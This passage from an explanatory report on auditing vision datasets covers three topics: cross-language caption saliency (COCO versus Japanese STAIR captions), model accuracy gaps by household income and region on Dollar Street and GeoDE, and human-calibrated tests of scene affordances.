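Their example is a photograph of Balinese dancers from an Indonesian-speaking area. Both Indonesian captions mention dancers, so "dancer" and "person" each have a saliency of 2/2 = 1. One of the three Dutch captions mentions dancers, another mentions "two people in costume", and the third mentions only an Asian costume and a performance. Therefore, in Dutch, "person" has a saliency of 2/3 and "dancer" has a saliency of 1/3.

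The method extracts only nouns, so it doesn't count the adjective "Balinese", the most culturally specific word in the example. Both Indonesian captions describe the costume or dancers as Balinese, but only one of the Dutch captions does. Berger and Ponti also tracked only kinds of things mentioned at least 100 times in Crossmodal, along with the broader categories above them, so a regional garment mentioned 30 times would count only as clothing.

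They applied the measure to 31 of Crossmodal's languages, after translating the captions into English and marking by hand which of 25 broad categories appeared in each image. In a check of 155 captions, 97% of the entities the software extracted were correct, and it found 97% of those it should have. In the images where they appear, animals (average saliency 0.69), food (0.67) and people (0.66) have high saliency in every language, while bags (0.11), clocks and watches (0.09) and jewellery (0.07) have low saliency. Saliency varies most between languages for sky, plants and mountains, with standard deviations of 0.11, 0.07 and 0.06. COCO has no label for sky or mountains, so its object labels can't be used to measure how often its English captions leave them out.

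Languages spoken near each other tend to have similar saliency patterns, with a correlation of 0.34 between geographical distance and difference in saliency. The correlation is 0.26 for distance within language families. Both correlations are weak, and similar languages may also produce similar translation errors.

The most useful comparison for an auditor of COCO is between its English captions and STAIR's Japanese captions. Both sets describe the same photographs, with about five captions per image in each language.

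| Mentioned more in English | English / Japanese | Mentioned more in Japanese | Japanese / English |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Writing implements | 2.06 | Clothing | 2.09 |
| Kitchen utensils | 1.43 | Body parts | 1.51 |
| Buildings | 1.42 | Mountains | 1.42 |
| Furniture | 1.39 | Musical instruments | 1.32 |
| Bodies of water | 1.27 | Bags | 1.18 |

All of these differences are statistically significant except the one for musical instruments. With some 120,000 images, even small differences can be significant, so their sizes are more useful to an auditor. Japanese writers mentioned clothing about twice as often, so COCO's English captions would be a poor basis for estimating how often people notice what others are wearing. Shirts were the only clothing item mentioned significantly more in Japanese in both COCO and Crossmodal, so the result doesn't show that Japanese writers are better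 at recording culturally specific dress.

Japanese writers mentioned mountains more often, but English writers more often mentioned buildings, furniture and water, which are usually part of the setting. So the table also doesn't show that Japanese writers attended more to the background in general.

### Do photographs from East Asia contain more?

The photographs themselves may differ in how much there is to describe. In 2006 Miyamoto, Nisbett and Masuda proposed that Japanese surroundings are more crowded with objects and draw any viewer's attention to context. Berger and Ponti tested this by comparing Crossmodal's photographs from Japanese-speaking and English-speaking areas. Writers in all 31 languages mentioned more entities in the Japanese photographs.

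The 31 results are not independent, because every group described the same two sets of about 100 photographs. A few photographs of busy street festivals in the Japanese set could produce the whole result. Crossmodal does have such clusters. Berger and Ponti found that 17 of the 100 Ukrainian photographs came from a single protest. They also counted what people mentioned rather than what was in the picture. The test concerns Japan, so it can't establish anything about East Asia as a whole.

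They also asked whether people mention more when a picture comes from a place where their own language is spoken. Most didn't. Filipino, Vietnamese, Japanese and Thai writers were the main exceptions, but the Japanese result may not be due to familiarity, since everyone else mentioned more in the Japanese photographs too. Japanese captions of Tokyo may be longer than English captions of Chicago because of what the photographs show, so an auditor should compare languages only on identical images.

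### From language to culture

English and Japanese captions of the same images may differ because their writers received different instructions, not because of culture. Berger and Ponti print the instructions for COCO and STAIR, and only COCO's told writers to leave out unimportant details, which could easily include a person's shirt. Kamath and colleagues' experiment showed that instructions can strongly change what people mention. But they can't easily explain the whole gap in mentions of clothing, because Crossmodal gave everyone the same instructions and its Japanese captions still mentioned clothing 3.78 times as often as its English captions.

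Crossmodal has a different weakness in that a few people may have written most of the captions in a language. Berger and Ponti believe there were only two annotators per language, but Thapliyal and colleagues describe two per image, from a pool whose size they don't give. STAIR had 2,100 workers, so personal habits are unlikely to explain the COCO result, though a different kind of worker might still have written differently. An auditor could check this with YJ Captions, a separate Japanese set covering 26,500 COCO images. If STAIR and YJ Captions differ on clothing as much as STAIR and COCO do, the cause isn't the language.

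Translation adds its own errors. Berger and Ponti point out that when a thing has no English name, translation may replace its name with a more general word, which would make other languages look vaguer than they are. They dropped Bengali, Maori, Quechua, Telugu and Swahili, Crossmodal's only sub-Saharan African language, because machine translation was too poor. Ye and colleagues had native speakers rate GPT-4's translations, which averaged 4.68 out of 5. But the speakers rated only translations of captions written by models, whose plain sentences are probably easier to translate than human ones.

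Grammar could also explain some of what psychologists have attributed to culture. English speakers usually say that a cup is on the table, while Japanese speakers usually name the table first. Tajima and Duffield (2012), in *Linguistic versus cultural relativity*, reasoned that naming the background first might direct attention to it. Chinese doesn't share the Japanese order to the same extent, so they compared speakers of all three languages. The Japanese speakers described and remembered more background than either the English or the Chinese speakers, which is hard to explain by a shared East Asian culture.

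*Does Language Matter?* (2016) ran a similar test with 30 speakers each of English, Chinese and Korean. Korean word order resembles that of Japanese, and the study again found a difference between the two East Asian groups. Neither study isolates the effect of grammar, because Japan and Korea differ from China in many other ways. One is politeness, since starting with the main point before giving any background can seem rude in Korean and Japanese.

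Speakers of one language can also belong to many cultures. Crossmodal's paper doesn't give the annotators' countries, so its Spanish captions could come from Madrid, Lima or both. COCO's makers didn't record where their caption writers lived either, so its English captions can't be taken to represent American culture in the comparison with STAIR. Ye and colleagues warn against assuming that everyone who speaks a language describes the world in the same way, and present their findings as averages over many captions.

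Nobody seems to have collected the captions needed to separate the effects of language and culture in COCO. Researchers could give the same photographs and English instructions to English speakers in Lagos, Delhi and Chicago, which would vary the culture while keeping the language fixed. They could also ask bilingual people in one city to write in a randomly assigned language, which would vary the language while keeping the culture fixed. Each group would need dozens of writers, with several describing every image, so that researchers could compare differences between groups with the ordinary differences between people in the same group.

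## Testing recognition of homes and household objects by country and income

To test whether a model recognises a toilet in rural Malawi, an auditor needs labelled photographs from many countries and kinds of household. Comparing captions can't establish this. COCO is a poor source of these photographs because it has few pictures from Africa and much of Asia and no record of anyone's income.

### Dollar Street

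Most tests of this kind use Dollar Street, a collection of household photographs labelled by country and income. Gapminder, a Swedish foundation, created it to show how people live at different income levels. Its photographers spent up to a day in each home, working through a list of things to photograph, such as toothbrushes, the stove and the toilet. Families volunteered and signed a consent form, and photographers could offer them only a small gift, such as a family portrait.

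The income figures are estimates of consumption. Gapminder adds up what a household reports consuming in a month, including any food it grows, and divides the total by the number of adults, counting each child as a fraction of an adult. It then adjusts for local prices.

For their 2019 test, DeVries and colleagues used an earlier version of the collection, with photographs from 264 homes in 54 countries. They kept 117 of its 135 classes, dropping abstract ones such as "most loved item". Gaviria Rojas, Diamos and colleagues released a larger version in *The Dollar Street Dataset* (2022), with 38,479 images from 404 homes in 63 countries, covering 289 topics.

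Neither version is a random sample of the world's homes. The later release has 4,704 images from India but only 45 from Canada, and the Canadian images all come from one household. According to the dataset's *Supplementary Materials* (2022), collection began in 2014, so some homes may look different now.

Income and region are also hard to separate. In *Exploring Why Object Recognition Performance Degrades Across Income Levels and Geographies*, Gustafson, Richards and colleagues (2023) divided the usable images into three income groups. In the lowest group, 56% of the images came from Africa and none came from Europe, so a low score for poor homes partly reflects poor recognition of objects in African homes.

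### Running a test by income

The auditor first matches Dollar Street's topics to labels the model can produce. For models trained on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, Gaviria Rojas and colleagues found matches for 96 topics, leaving 21,536 images. The model then ranks its predictions for each image. Top-1 accuracy is the share of images for which the first prediction is right, and top-5 accuracy is the share for which any of the first five is right. The auditor then groups the images by household income and calculates the model's accuracy on each group.

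The groups can be quartiles, with equal numbers of images in each. *Fairness Indicators for Systematic Assessments of Visual Feature Extractors* (2022) uses a formula instead:

$$\text{group} = \text{round}\left(\frac{\ln(\text{monthly income})}{3}\right)$$

The three income groups have cut-offs at about $90 and $1,800 a month. The poorest quartile of images goes up to about $195, so "low income" covers a wider range of homes in a study that uses quartiles than in one that uses these groups.

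*Fairness Indicators* also averages within each household before averaging across households, because photographs from the same home look alike. Suppose a model recognises 80 of 100 photographs from one poor home and 2 of 10 from another. Its accuracy is 75% when all the photographs are pooled, but 50% when the two homes' accuracies are averaged. The second figure is the better estimate of how the model would do in a new home.

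### Accuracy in richer and poorer homes

In February 2019, DeVries and colleagues tested commercial image-recognition services from Microsoft, Google, Amazon, IBM and Clarifai, along with a network trained on the public Tencent ML Images collection. They sorted the photographs into ten income groups of about 2,370 each. For each photograph, annotators in the United States judged whether any of a system's top five labels matched the correct label.

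All six systems did better in richer homes. Accuracy was about 10 percentage points lower in homes with incomes under $50 a month than in those with more than $3,500. (DeVries and colleagues write in one place that the "error rate" was lower in the poorer homes, but they mean accuracy.) They also report a gap of 15 to 20 points between the United States and Somalia or Burkina Faso, though their detailed results mention only a gap of about 15 points, for Amazon's service.

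These figures are less precise than one would expect from the number of photographs, because the ten groups had only about 26 of the 264 homes each. One dark kitchen could account for many of the photographs in a group that were hardest to recognize. But the same pattern appeared in six systems, so it is unlikely to be a quirk of one company's software.

Gaviria Rojas and colleagues found a much larger gap when they tested seven types of network trained on ImageNet. Average top-5 accuracy rose from 18.0% in the poorest quartile to 34.1% in the second, 44.7% in the third and 57.4% in the richest. The 39-point gap doesn't show that recognition had become less equal since 2019, because the scoring was different. The 2019 annotators could accept any label that seemed to fit, whereas these networks had to produce one of the matching ImageNet classes.

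### Unfamiliar objects and unfamiliar settings

One photograph in the 2019 paper shows soap in a Nepalese home with an income of $288 a month. All six systems misidentified it as food, with labels including bread, cheese and burger, because it didn't look like the soap they had been trained to recognise.

For soap in a British home with an income of $1,890 a month, two systems suggested a soap dispenser. The other four mostly named its surroundings, such as a sink, tap or toilet. Systems clearly rely a lot on the setting, which is a problem when the setting is unusual. A toothbrush looks much the same in most homes, but a family without a bathroom has to keep it somewhere else. A network trained mostly on images of toothbrushes next to sinks may miss it there.

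An auditor could test whether the setting or the object's appearance causes an error by cropping each photograph to the object. If the model then recognises the toothbrush, the setting caused the error. If it still labels the soap as food, the cause is the soap's appearance. Dollar Street labels whole images, so someone would have to make the crops by hand.

A third cause of apparent mistakes is that Dollar Street labels things by use, so a picture of a hand can have the label "toothbrush" if the family cleans their teeth with their hands. *Culture Affordance Atlas* (2025) relabels the collection to deal with such cases.

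Gustafson and colleagues looked for visual causes systematically. They asked annotators in Indonesia to compare each photograph with three typical pictures of the same kind of object, and to mark how it differed. The annotators chose from 16 factors, including pose, colour, texture and lighting. For each factor *X*, Gustafson and colleagues then calculated an error ratio:

$$\text{error ratio} = \frac{P(X \mid \text{error}) - P(X)}{P(X)}$$

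If 5% of all photographs have an unusual texture, but 10% of the misrecognised ones do, the ratio is 1. A ratio of 0 means the factor is as common among misrecognised photographs as among all photographs.

CLIP's top-5 accuracy was 62% in low-income homes, 83% in middle-income homes and 93% in high-income homes. Across all homes, the factors most closely tied to mistakes were texture (0.88), blocked objects (0.76) and objects that were too small (0.73). In low-income homes, the main factors were texture (1.7), blocked objects and dark lighting.

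The ratio of 1.7 for low-income homes probably exaggerates the effect of texture. CLIP got 38% of the low-income photographs wrong, so a ratio calculated within that group couldn't exceed 1/0.38 − 1, or about 1.6, even if CLIP failed on every photograph with an unusual texture. Either the comparison was with photographs from all homes, or CLIP failed on very nearly every low-income photograph with an unusual texture. Annotators marked texture in 10.2% of low-income photographs and roughly 5% of all photographs, so a comparison with all homes would give a ratio of about 1.1 for low-income homes even if texture had no effect on CLIP. The overall ratio of 0.88 is better evidence, since differences between income groups would produce only about 0.3 of it.

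In a small experiment, a network trained to rely less on texture recognised 29.3% of the low-income photographs marked for texture, compared with 25.2% for an ordinary network. Texture therefore seems to cause some of the mistakes, but most remained after this correction.

Gustafson and colleagues found little sign that image resolution caused the differences in accuracy, since its correlation with accuracy was below 0.05. The number of training images per class also explained little of the differences.

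Doubtful labels are harder to rule out as a cause of the accuracy gap. The Indonesian annotators disputed the label of 18.1% of the photographs. When annotators from six countries checked the disputed ones, those from the region where a photograph was taken rejected the label 49.1% of the time, and those from elsewhere 46.8%. Local knowledge made almost no difference, but many of the labels remained in doubt. If doubtful labels are more common in photographs of poorer homes, part of the gap comes from Dollar Street's labels rather than from the models.

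### Searching for household items with CLIP

Nwatu, Ignat and Mihalcea (2023), in *Bridging the Digital Divide*, tested CLIP on the later release of Dollar Street. They first used CLIP to score the similarity between each photograph and a sentence such as "This is a photo of a toilet". The average score was 0.233 in the poorest quartile, 0.250 in the next, and 0.257 and 0.256 in the two richest. Photographs from the poorest homes also had the lowest scores with two larger versions of CLIP.

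They then measured recall, the share of the correct images that a search returns. If Dollar Street had 300 photographs of toilets, they would take the 300 images that CLIP scored highest for "toilet" and count how many showed toilets. Across all topics, CLIP missed 86.5% of the correct images in the poorest quartile. For toilet paper, recall rose from 7.3% in the poorest quartile to 36.7% in the second, 69.9% in the third and 86.5% in the richest. A similar pattern held for 137 of the 199 topics with images from all four quartiles.

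Seven of the ten countries with the worst recall were in Africa and had low average incomes. The country results are less reliable than the results by quartile, because the dataset includes only one or two homes from some countries.

Recall of 13.5% in the poorest quartile looks far worse than the 62% accuracy that Gustafson and colleagues found for low-income homes, although both teams used the same version of CLIP. They used different topics and income groups, but the main reason for the gap is probably that a search ranks all the images against each other. Suppose a collection has five pictures of toilets from rich homes, each scoring 0.30, and five from poor homes, each scoring 0.24. It also has five pictures of rich homes' bathrooms without a toilet, each scoring 0.26. A search for ten toilets returns the five toilets from rich homes and the five bathrooms, but no toilets from poor homes.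 CLIP might still label every toilet from a poor home correctly, because "toilet" only has to score higher than the other labels for that picture.

Small differences in score can therefore have large effects when people use CLIP to search or filter images. The makers of LAION used a CLIP score of 0.30 as the cut-off for whether a text was relevant to its image. With any such cut-off, lower scores for pictures of poor homes would tend to lead to more of them being removed.

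High scores for poor homes can also be misleading. Nwatu and colleagues found that some pictures for the topic "get water" scored well because a lake or puddle was visible, so a high score doesn't show that CLIP recognised someone fetching water. They also found that CLIP represented toilets in poor Nigerian homes much like backyards in rich Chinese homes.

### Recognising rooms

Objects are only part of a home. Greene, Josyula and colleagues (2024), in *Digital divides in scene recognition*, tested whether models could name the room. They used nearly a million photographs without people in them:

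- 1,193 from Dollar Street, showing bathrooms, bedrooms, kitchens and living rooms
- 118,690 from Airbnb listings in 219 countries and territories
- 795,856 from Airbnb listings across the United States

Six networks that had learned 365 types of scene from Places, a collection of web images, were tested on Dollar Street photos of rooms. One of them, ResNet-50, identified the scene correctly on its first guess for 55% of the Places test images but only 33% of the Dollar Street rooms. All six tended to do better in richer homes and in countries with a higher Human Development Index (HDI), which combines income, education and life expectancy.

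Most of the Airbnb photographs had no room label, so Greene and colleagues measured how unsure the networks were. Entropy does this using the probability $p_k$ that a network gives each type of scene:

$$H = -\sum_{k=1}^{365} p_k \log_2 p_k$$

Entropy, which measures a network's uncertainty, is 0 bits if the network assigns all probability to one scene and about 8.5 bits if it assigns every scene equal probability. On Airbnb, average entropy was 3.09 bits in countries with a very high HDI and 3.23 in those with a low one. This difference is slight, and HDI explained only about 1% of the variation. Within the United States, entropy was also slightly higher in poorer counties, but the effect was even weaker.

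Greene and colleagues picked out nine labels that would be offensive for someone's home, including "slum", "jail cell", "landfill" and "ruin". At least one was among the networks' top five guesses for 27% of the Dollar Street images, compared with 1.4% of the American Airbnb photographs and about 12% expected from five random guesses. Within Dollar Street, this happened more often in poorer homes. However, a label can be in fifth place with a very low probability, and software that displayed only the first guess would seldom show one of the nine.

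Greene and colleagues also asked GPT-4V, an early OpenAI model that accepts images, to name the type of place in each Dollar Street photograph:

| HDI of country | Correct | Vague answer | Offensive answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Low | 43% | 37% | 3% |
| Medium | 56% | 34% | 2% |
| High | 79% | 15% | 0.6% |
| Very high | 91% | 5% | 0% |

Vague answers such as "room" or "dwelling" could come from uncertainty or from training that discourages offensive labels, but they don't account for the whole gap. Assuming they were all scored as wrong, GPT-4V's specific answers were right 68% of the time for countries with a low HDI and 96% of the time for those with a very high HDI.

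The results for Airbnb suggest that the country matters less than the home. On 887 labelled photographs from 12 countries, GPT-4V's accuracy ranged only from 79% in countries with low HDI to 82% in those with very high HDI, and none of its answers was offensive. Airbnb hosts in poor countries have homes that they can advertise to travellers, and they usually photograph them at their best. On Dollar Street, HDI also made no significant difference to GPT-4V's accuracy once Greene and colleagues took family income into account.

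GPT-4V's accuracy varied with income even within the United States. Across seven counties, it rose from 80% in the poorer ones to 91% in the richer ones.

Greene and colleagues report a further bias in CLIP, which matched photographs of richer homes more closely with 20 positive words and those of poorer homes with 20 negative ones. This result is harder to interpret because the negative words included "poverty" and the positive ones "vacation", so some of the difference may reflect accurate description rather than bias.

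### Testing geography with similar photographs

Dollar Street's photographs differ in lighting, distance and clutter as well as in what they show. In *GeoDE*, Ramaswamy, Lin and colleagues (2023) controlled for much of this by commissioning new pictures. More than 4,500 paid workers took 61,940 photographs of 40 kinds of object, with roughly equal numbers from Africa, the Americas, East Asia, Europe, South-East Asia and West Asia. Each object had to be well lit, unobstructed and in the foreground, and had to fill at least a quarter of the picture.

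These rules limit darkness, blocked views and small objects, which are three of the problems that Gustafson and colleagues linked to mistakes. Differences between regions are then more likely to come from the objects themselves.

| Region | CLIP's accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| Europe | 85.8% |
| Americas | 84.4% |
| West Asia | 84.0% |
| South-East Asia | 81.9% |
| East Asia | 79.9% |
| Africa | 78.7% |

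The accuracy gap between Europe and Africa was seven points. A model trained on part of ImageNet had almost the same gap, with lower accuracy in every region. East Asia had the second-lowest accuracy, although most of its pictures came from China, Japan and South Korea, so low income can't be the only cause of regional differences.

The differences between regions were much larger for some objects than in the averages. CLIP recognised over 88% of fences in Europe but 60% in Africa and 59% in South-East Asia. For stoves, accuracy was 95% in the Americas and 67% in East Asia. Ramaswamy and colleagues found that chance couldn't explain such differences for 21 of the 40 objects, even under a strict test.

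GeoDE's makers deliberately chose objects that seemed likely to look different around the world, so a random selection would probably produce a smaller gap. GeoDE also probably misses the poorest homes. It records no household income, and its contributors needed a phone and access to a crowd-work platform. The makers eventually defined a stove as "any cooking surface either electric, gas, induction", which excludes the wood and charcoal stoves that many poor families use.

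*DataComp* (2023), a project that compares ways of selecting training data, found smaller gaps between the worst group and the rest on GeoDE than on Dollar Street. *DIG In* (2023), which tests image generators, attributes the unusual African pictures in Dollar Street to the dataset's focus on poor, remote homes and its lack of a minimum size for objects. A model can therefore do well on GeoDE and still fail on pictures from poor homes, so an auditor should run both tests.

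### Has the gap closed?

The gap has narrowed in some newer models but hasn't closed. The best comparison over time is in *DINOv3* (2025), which tests three generations of image networks from Meta on Dollar Street using the same three income groups:

| Accuracy | SEERv2 | DINOv2 | DINOv3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Low income | 59.7% | 67.4% | 69.6% |
| Medium income | 78.5% | 83.3% | 85.7% |
| High income | 86.6% | 90.5% | 90.9% |
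| Gap between high and low | 26.9 points | 23.1 points | 21.3 points |
| Africa | 65.9% | 74.0% | 76.7% |
| Europe | 85.6% | 89.7% | 90.7% |

From SEERv2 to DINOv3, the accuracy gap between high and low incomes shrank by about a fifth, and the gap between Europe and Africa fell from 19.7 to 14.0 points. But DINOv3 makes 3.3 times as many mistakes on photographs from low-income homes as on those from high-income homes, up from 3.0 times for SEERv2. Much of the narrowing in points may have happened because high-income accuracy had little room left to rise.

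(The figures in the earlier paper, *DINOv2* (2023), need checking before anyone quotes them. Its text says that accuracy was 25.7% lower in Africa than in Europe, but its own table gives 74.0% and 89.7%, a relative difference of 17.5%.)

*SigLIP 2* (2025) describes a CLIP-like Google model trained on a mixture of English and multilingual data, partly to improve cultural diversity. For one model size, accuracy on Dollar Street rose from 52.1% to 55.2%. The researchers found very small benefits or none when they split those results by income or GeoDE's results by region, so adding other languages evidently doesn't guarantee better recognition of poor people's homes.

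The most recent study, *STAMP* (2026), presents a way to predict how well a model will handle unfamiliar images and compares many networks on 1,600 Dollar Street images. The networks it ranked higher were more accurate for all income groups, but the gains were larger in richer homes. The sample includes only homes with incomes of $210 to $1,841 a month, so it excludes the very poorest homes, where the three Meta models had improved most.

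Overall scores on GeoDE are now high. In *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models* (2025), the error rate fell from 6.0% with a billion training examples to 4.9% with 10 billion, but only to 4.8% with 100 billion. CLIP's error rate was about 17% in Ramaswamy and colleagues' test. These overall figures don't show whether the remaining errors are concentrated in one region.

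All these newer results are for image networks and matching models. GPT-4V, the only chat assistant among the systems tested, is several generations old, so its 43% accuracy in countries with a low HDI is a poor guide to the accuracy of current assistants. An auditor would need to rerun the Dollar Street test on the assistant being audited.

### Which of these systems learned from COCO?

None of these studies tests the effect of training on COCO. CLIP's original training data didn't include it. Gaviria Rojas and colleagues tested networks trained on ImageNet, while Greene and colleagues tested networks trained on Places and, in some cases, ImageNet. The sixth system in the 2019 test was trained on Tencent ML Images. The training data of GPT-4V and the five commercial services is not public, so they may have been trained on COCO. SigLIP 2 and DINOv3 learned from collections so much larger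 than COCO that COCO could explain little of their behaviour.

The results are still relevant to COCO because ImageNet has similar geographical gaps. But they come from models trained on similar data, and the difference in accuracy could be quite a bit larger or smaller for a model trained on COCO.

A direct test would be fairly simple because COCO and Dollar Street both include toilets, toothbrushes, beds, refrigerators, sinks and televisions. An auditor could train an object detector on COCO alone, run it on Dollar Street's photographs of these objects and compare its accuracy by household income. To find out how much of any gap came from COCO's choice of photographs, the auditor would also have to train the same detector on an equally large collection with a different mix of countries and incomes.

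## Testing what models know about what people can do in a scene

A model can label a kitchen correctly and still fail to identify where a visitor could sit. Tests of object and room recognition miss much of what people understand from a photograph, such as what happens in the place and what someone could do there. COCO's captions include little of this information, so an auditor needs descriptions that people wrote in answer to other questions.

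### Where, what and why in COCO photographs

In *What Vision-Language Models 'See' when they See Scenes*, Cafagna, van Deemter and Gatt (2021) took 1,000 COCO photographs with at least one person in each and asked three Mechanical Turk workers per photograph where it was taken. The COCO caption for one picture describes a batter about to swing in a packed stadium, while a worker wrote "the picture is shot in a baseball field".

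They then tested whether three models could tell if a description belonged to a picture or came from a different one. Guessing gets 50%.

| Description | LXMERT | VisualBERT | CLIP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| COCO caption | 79.3% | 64.4% | 99.1% |
| Long spoken description of the objects | 59.1% | 65.2% | 98.7% |
| Where the picture was taken | 45.5% | 55.3% | 91.5% |

LXMERT and VisualBERT were trained on COCO captions, and both scored near chance on the descriptions of places. That training may be partly responsible, but LXMERT also lost 20 points on the spoken descriptions, which do name objects, so an unfamiliar style explains some of its failure. VisualBERT was weak even on COCO captions.

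CLIP scored the COCO caption higher than the other description of the same picture 95.7% of the time, probably mainly because the COCO captions were longer and more detailed. With single words, such as "motorbike" and "road", CLIP scored the word for the place higher 63% of the time.

Cafagna and colleagues conclude that CLIP recognises places by the objects in them. This matters for an audit because a model that recognises a kitchen by its oven is likely to miss a kitchen without one. Their evidence is mixed. CLIP's score for the description of the place fell as they covered one, two and then three typical objects, but covering more objects also hides more of the picture, and they didn't test covering equally large areas elsewhere. They also report that hiding the objects named in a caption made CLIP favour captions about objects. This happened in one of their collections, ADE20K, but on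 the COCO photographs the preference for captions about objects fell from 95.7% to 71.2%.

The same team later produced a much larger set, described in *HL Dataset* (Cafagna, van Deemter and Gatt, 2023). For each of 14,997 COCO photographs, three workers wrote where it was taken, what the person was doing, and why. One COCO caption describes a woman and a boy sitting in the snow outside a cabin. The workers wrote that the pair were at a ski resort, relaxing after skiing because they wanted to have a good time together.

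(The paper says that COCO's writers had to mention only clearly visible objects. The instructions that Chen and colleagues published contain no such rule, though their ban on unimportant details and on earlier or later events probably had a similar effect.)

Other workers rated how likely each of the 134,973 answers was, and the average was 4.47 out of 5. That suggests the answers are common sense, but the raters had qualified by agreeing well enough with people trained in a pilot study. Such a test tends to exclude anyone who reads scenes differently, which makes the ratings less useful for a cultural audit. The subject matter is also narrow and dominated by sport, with playing, skiing, surfing and skateboarding among the most common actions.

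Captioning models fine-tuned on these answers did worst at giving reasons. The best model's CIDEr score was 177 for actions, 146 for places and 78 for reasons, probably because people's reasons vary more. Training on reasons can also lead models to make the kind of unsupported guess that van Miltenburg criticised in human captions. One model, GIT, originally described a picture as two girls looking at their phones. After fine-tuning on text that combined all three kinds of answer, it added that they were waiting for their friend.

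### A score for questions without a right answer

"Where could you sit?" often has several good answers, so an auditor can't simply mark a model right or wrong. Rosenberg, Stadhard and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Learning from Pictures and Text*, instead measured how closely models' answers resembled people's. They used 40 photographs of ordinary places from their laboratory's unpublished collection, so no model could have trained on them, and set 15 tasks:

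| Group | Tasks |
| --- | --- |
| General knowledge | Describe the picture; name the type of place; list ten things in it |
| Affordances | List what one might do there; tell a blind person how to walk through it; say where you would sit and why |
| Senses | Describe sounds, smells and touch; judge the loudness; judge the temperature |
| Feelings | Describe your emotions there; say how safe you would feel; judge how attractive it is |
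| Future | Say how changeable the scene is; how predictable; how it might look over the next five minutes |

The researchers recruited 2,043 people online and collected ten descriptions per picture for each task. They also tested 18 models, including versions of GPT, Claude, Gemini, Mistral and LLaVA. The newest, such as Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5-mini, date from 2025. Each model wrote 100 descriptions per picture for each task under each of three sets of prompts. Together, the models produced more than 3.2 million descriptions.

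Software turned every description into a vector, so that descriptions with similar meanings had a small cosine distance between them. Rosenberg and colleagues then calculated the human-calibrated cosine distance, or HCD:

$$\text{HCD} = \frac{d - LB}{UB - LB}$$

- *d* is the median distance between the model's descriptions of a picture and people's descriptions of it.
- *LB*, the lower bound, is how far one person typically is from the others. They left out one person's description, measured its distance from the average of the rest, and repeated this for everyone.
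- *UB*, the upper bound, is how far apart descriptions of different pictures are. They measured the distance from people's descriptions of one picture to the average description of each other picture, and took the 95th percentile.

Suppose ten people say where they would sit in a photograph of a park, with a lower bound of 0.30 and an upper bound of 0.80. Three models might score as follows:

| Model (all numbers invented) | *d* | HCD | Meaning |
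| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.45 | (0.45 − 0.30) / 0.50 = 0.30 | Less like people than they are like each other |
| B | 0.25 | (0.25 − 0.30) / 0.50 = −0.10 | Closer to the average answer than a typical person is |
| C | 0.85 | (0.85 − 0.30) / 0.50 = 1.10 | Further off than a description of another picture |

The paper isn't explicit about whether *d* is the distance to each person's description or to their average. When reusing the score, it is better to use the average throughout, because distances to single descriptions are larger and would make every model look worse.

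HCD measures how closely a model's answers resemble people's, not whether they are correct. A model that points out a usable seat nobody mentioned will tend to score worse. The score can also exaggerate differences on tasks where people's answers hardly depend on the picture. If directions for walking through most places are similar, the upper and lower bounds are close together, and dividing by the small gap between them turns a slight difference into a large HCD.

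The scaling doesn't seem to have produced the main result. *Humans vs. AI* (Stadhard, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2026), a conference abstract from the same team, reports unscaled distances for 15 models. The average was 0.29 for affordances and 0.22 for general knowledge, so affordances were hardest on both measures. This isn't an independent replication, since it again used 40 images and the same 15 tasks.

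### The affordance gap

HCD was 0.178 higher for the affordance tasks than the average for the other four groups, which means the models' answers were further from people's by about 18% of the range between the two bounds. The standard error of 0.047 implies a 95% interval of roughly 0.07 to 0.28, so a gap almost certainly exists for these tasks, but its size is uncertain. Only three of the 15 tasks concern affordances.

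Length alone is unlikely to account for the difference between affordance tasks and the others. Models wrote 56 words on average and people 14, which could make their descriptions less similar on any task, but the models' answers were not significantly longer on affordance tasks.

When models received the same instructions as people, HCD was nearly the same for affordances and the senses, at 0.171 and 0.163 above its level for general knowledge. Rosenberg and colleagues then tried two other sets of prompts. They developed the first with GPT-4o-mini, choosing the wording that seemed to produce the most humanlike answers. For the second, each model wrote its own prompts. The first set lowered HCD by 0.27 for the senses, 0.23 for feelings and 0.18 for the future. Neither set detectably changed HCD for affordances.

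The claim that newer models are no better at affordances has weaker support. For each standard deviation in release date, HCD improved by an estimated 0.043 for the senses, 0.039 for feelings and 0.02 for affordances. The interval for affordances, −0.002 to 0.06, barely includes zero and overlaps heavily with the other two intervals, so affordance answers may have improved at the same rate as the rest.

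Some answers were worse than a description of a different picture would have been. This happened in 6.2% of cases for affordances, 8.6% for the senses and 1.2% for general knowledge.

### Six possible explanations

Rosenberg and colleagues tested six explanations for the gap:

| Explanation | Test | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Long prompts leave less room for the answer | Compare prompt lengths | No reliable difference between groups |
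| Models are less certain about affordances | Count hedges such as "maybe" | No more common than in other groups |
| Models give generic answers | Count HCDs below zero | 13.8% for affordances, 14.0% for general knowledge |
| The image network loses the layout | Replace pictures with detailed text | Average HCD rose from 0.16 to 0.22 |
| Models don't take the viewer's position | State where the viewer is standing | Small improvement, mostly for sitting |
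| Captions seldom describe affordances | Compare captions with how-to guides | Slightly fewer affordance words, far less use of "you" |

The third test can't rule out generic answers, because HCD falls below zero only when a model's answers are close to the human average. A model that gives the generic answer "walk, sit, relax" for every picture will still have an HCD above zero wherever people gave more specific answers.

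For the fourth test, one of the researchers wrote a description of each picture's layout. One describes a church with chairs immediately ahead and to the left, and an altar about 25 metres away, up two shallow stairs. Six models, the newest from each family, and 800 new participants then answered the walking and sitting questions from the text alone. The average HCD was 0.11 for the participants and 0.22 for the models. The text therefore contained much of what people needed, and the models made poorer use of it. Rosenberg and colleagues conclude that the image network isn't at fault. The test does show a problem elsewhere, but the image network could also be losing information.

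In this test, the six models averaged only 0.16 on walking and sitting when given photographs. The main result, from all 18 models, implies about 0.35 for affordances under the same instructions. Either the newest models are much better than the trend over time suggests, or most of the difficulty lies in the third task, listing what one might do. The paper doesn't discuss this gap, though the explanation would change what an auditor should test.

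### Do captions leave affordances out?

The sixth explanation is the most relevant to COCO. The philosopher Paul Grice argued that people don't tell each other what is already obvious. Everyone knows that a chair is for sitting on, so hardly anyone writes it in a caption. This form of reporting bias gives a model trained on captions little chance to learn what chairs are for.

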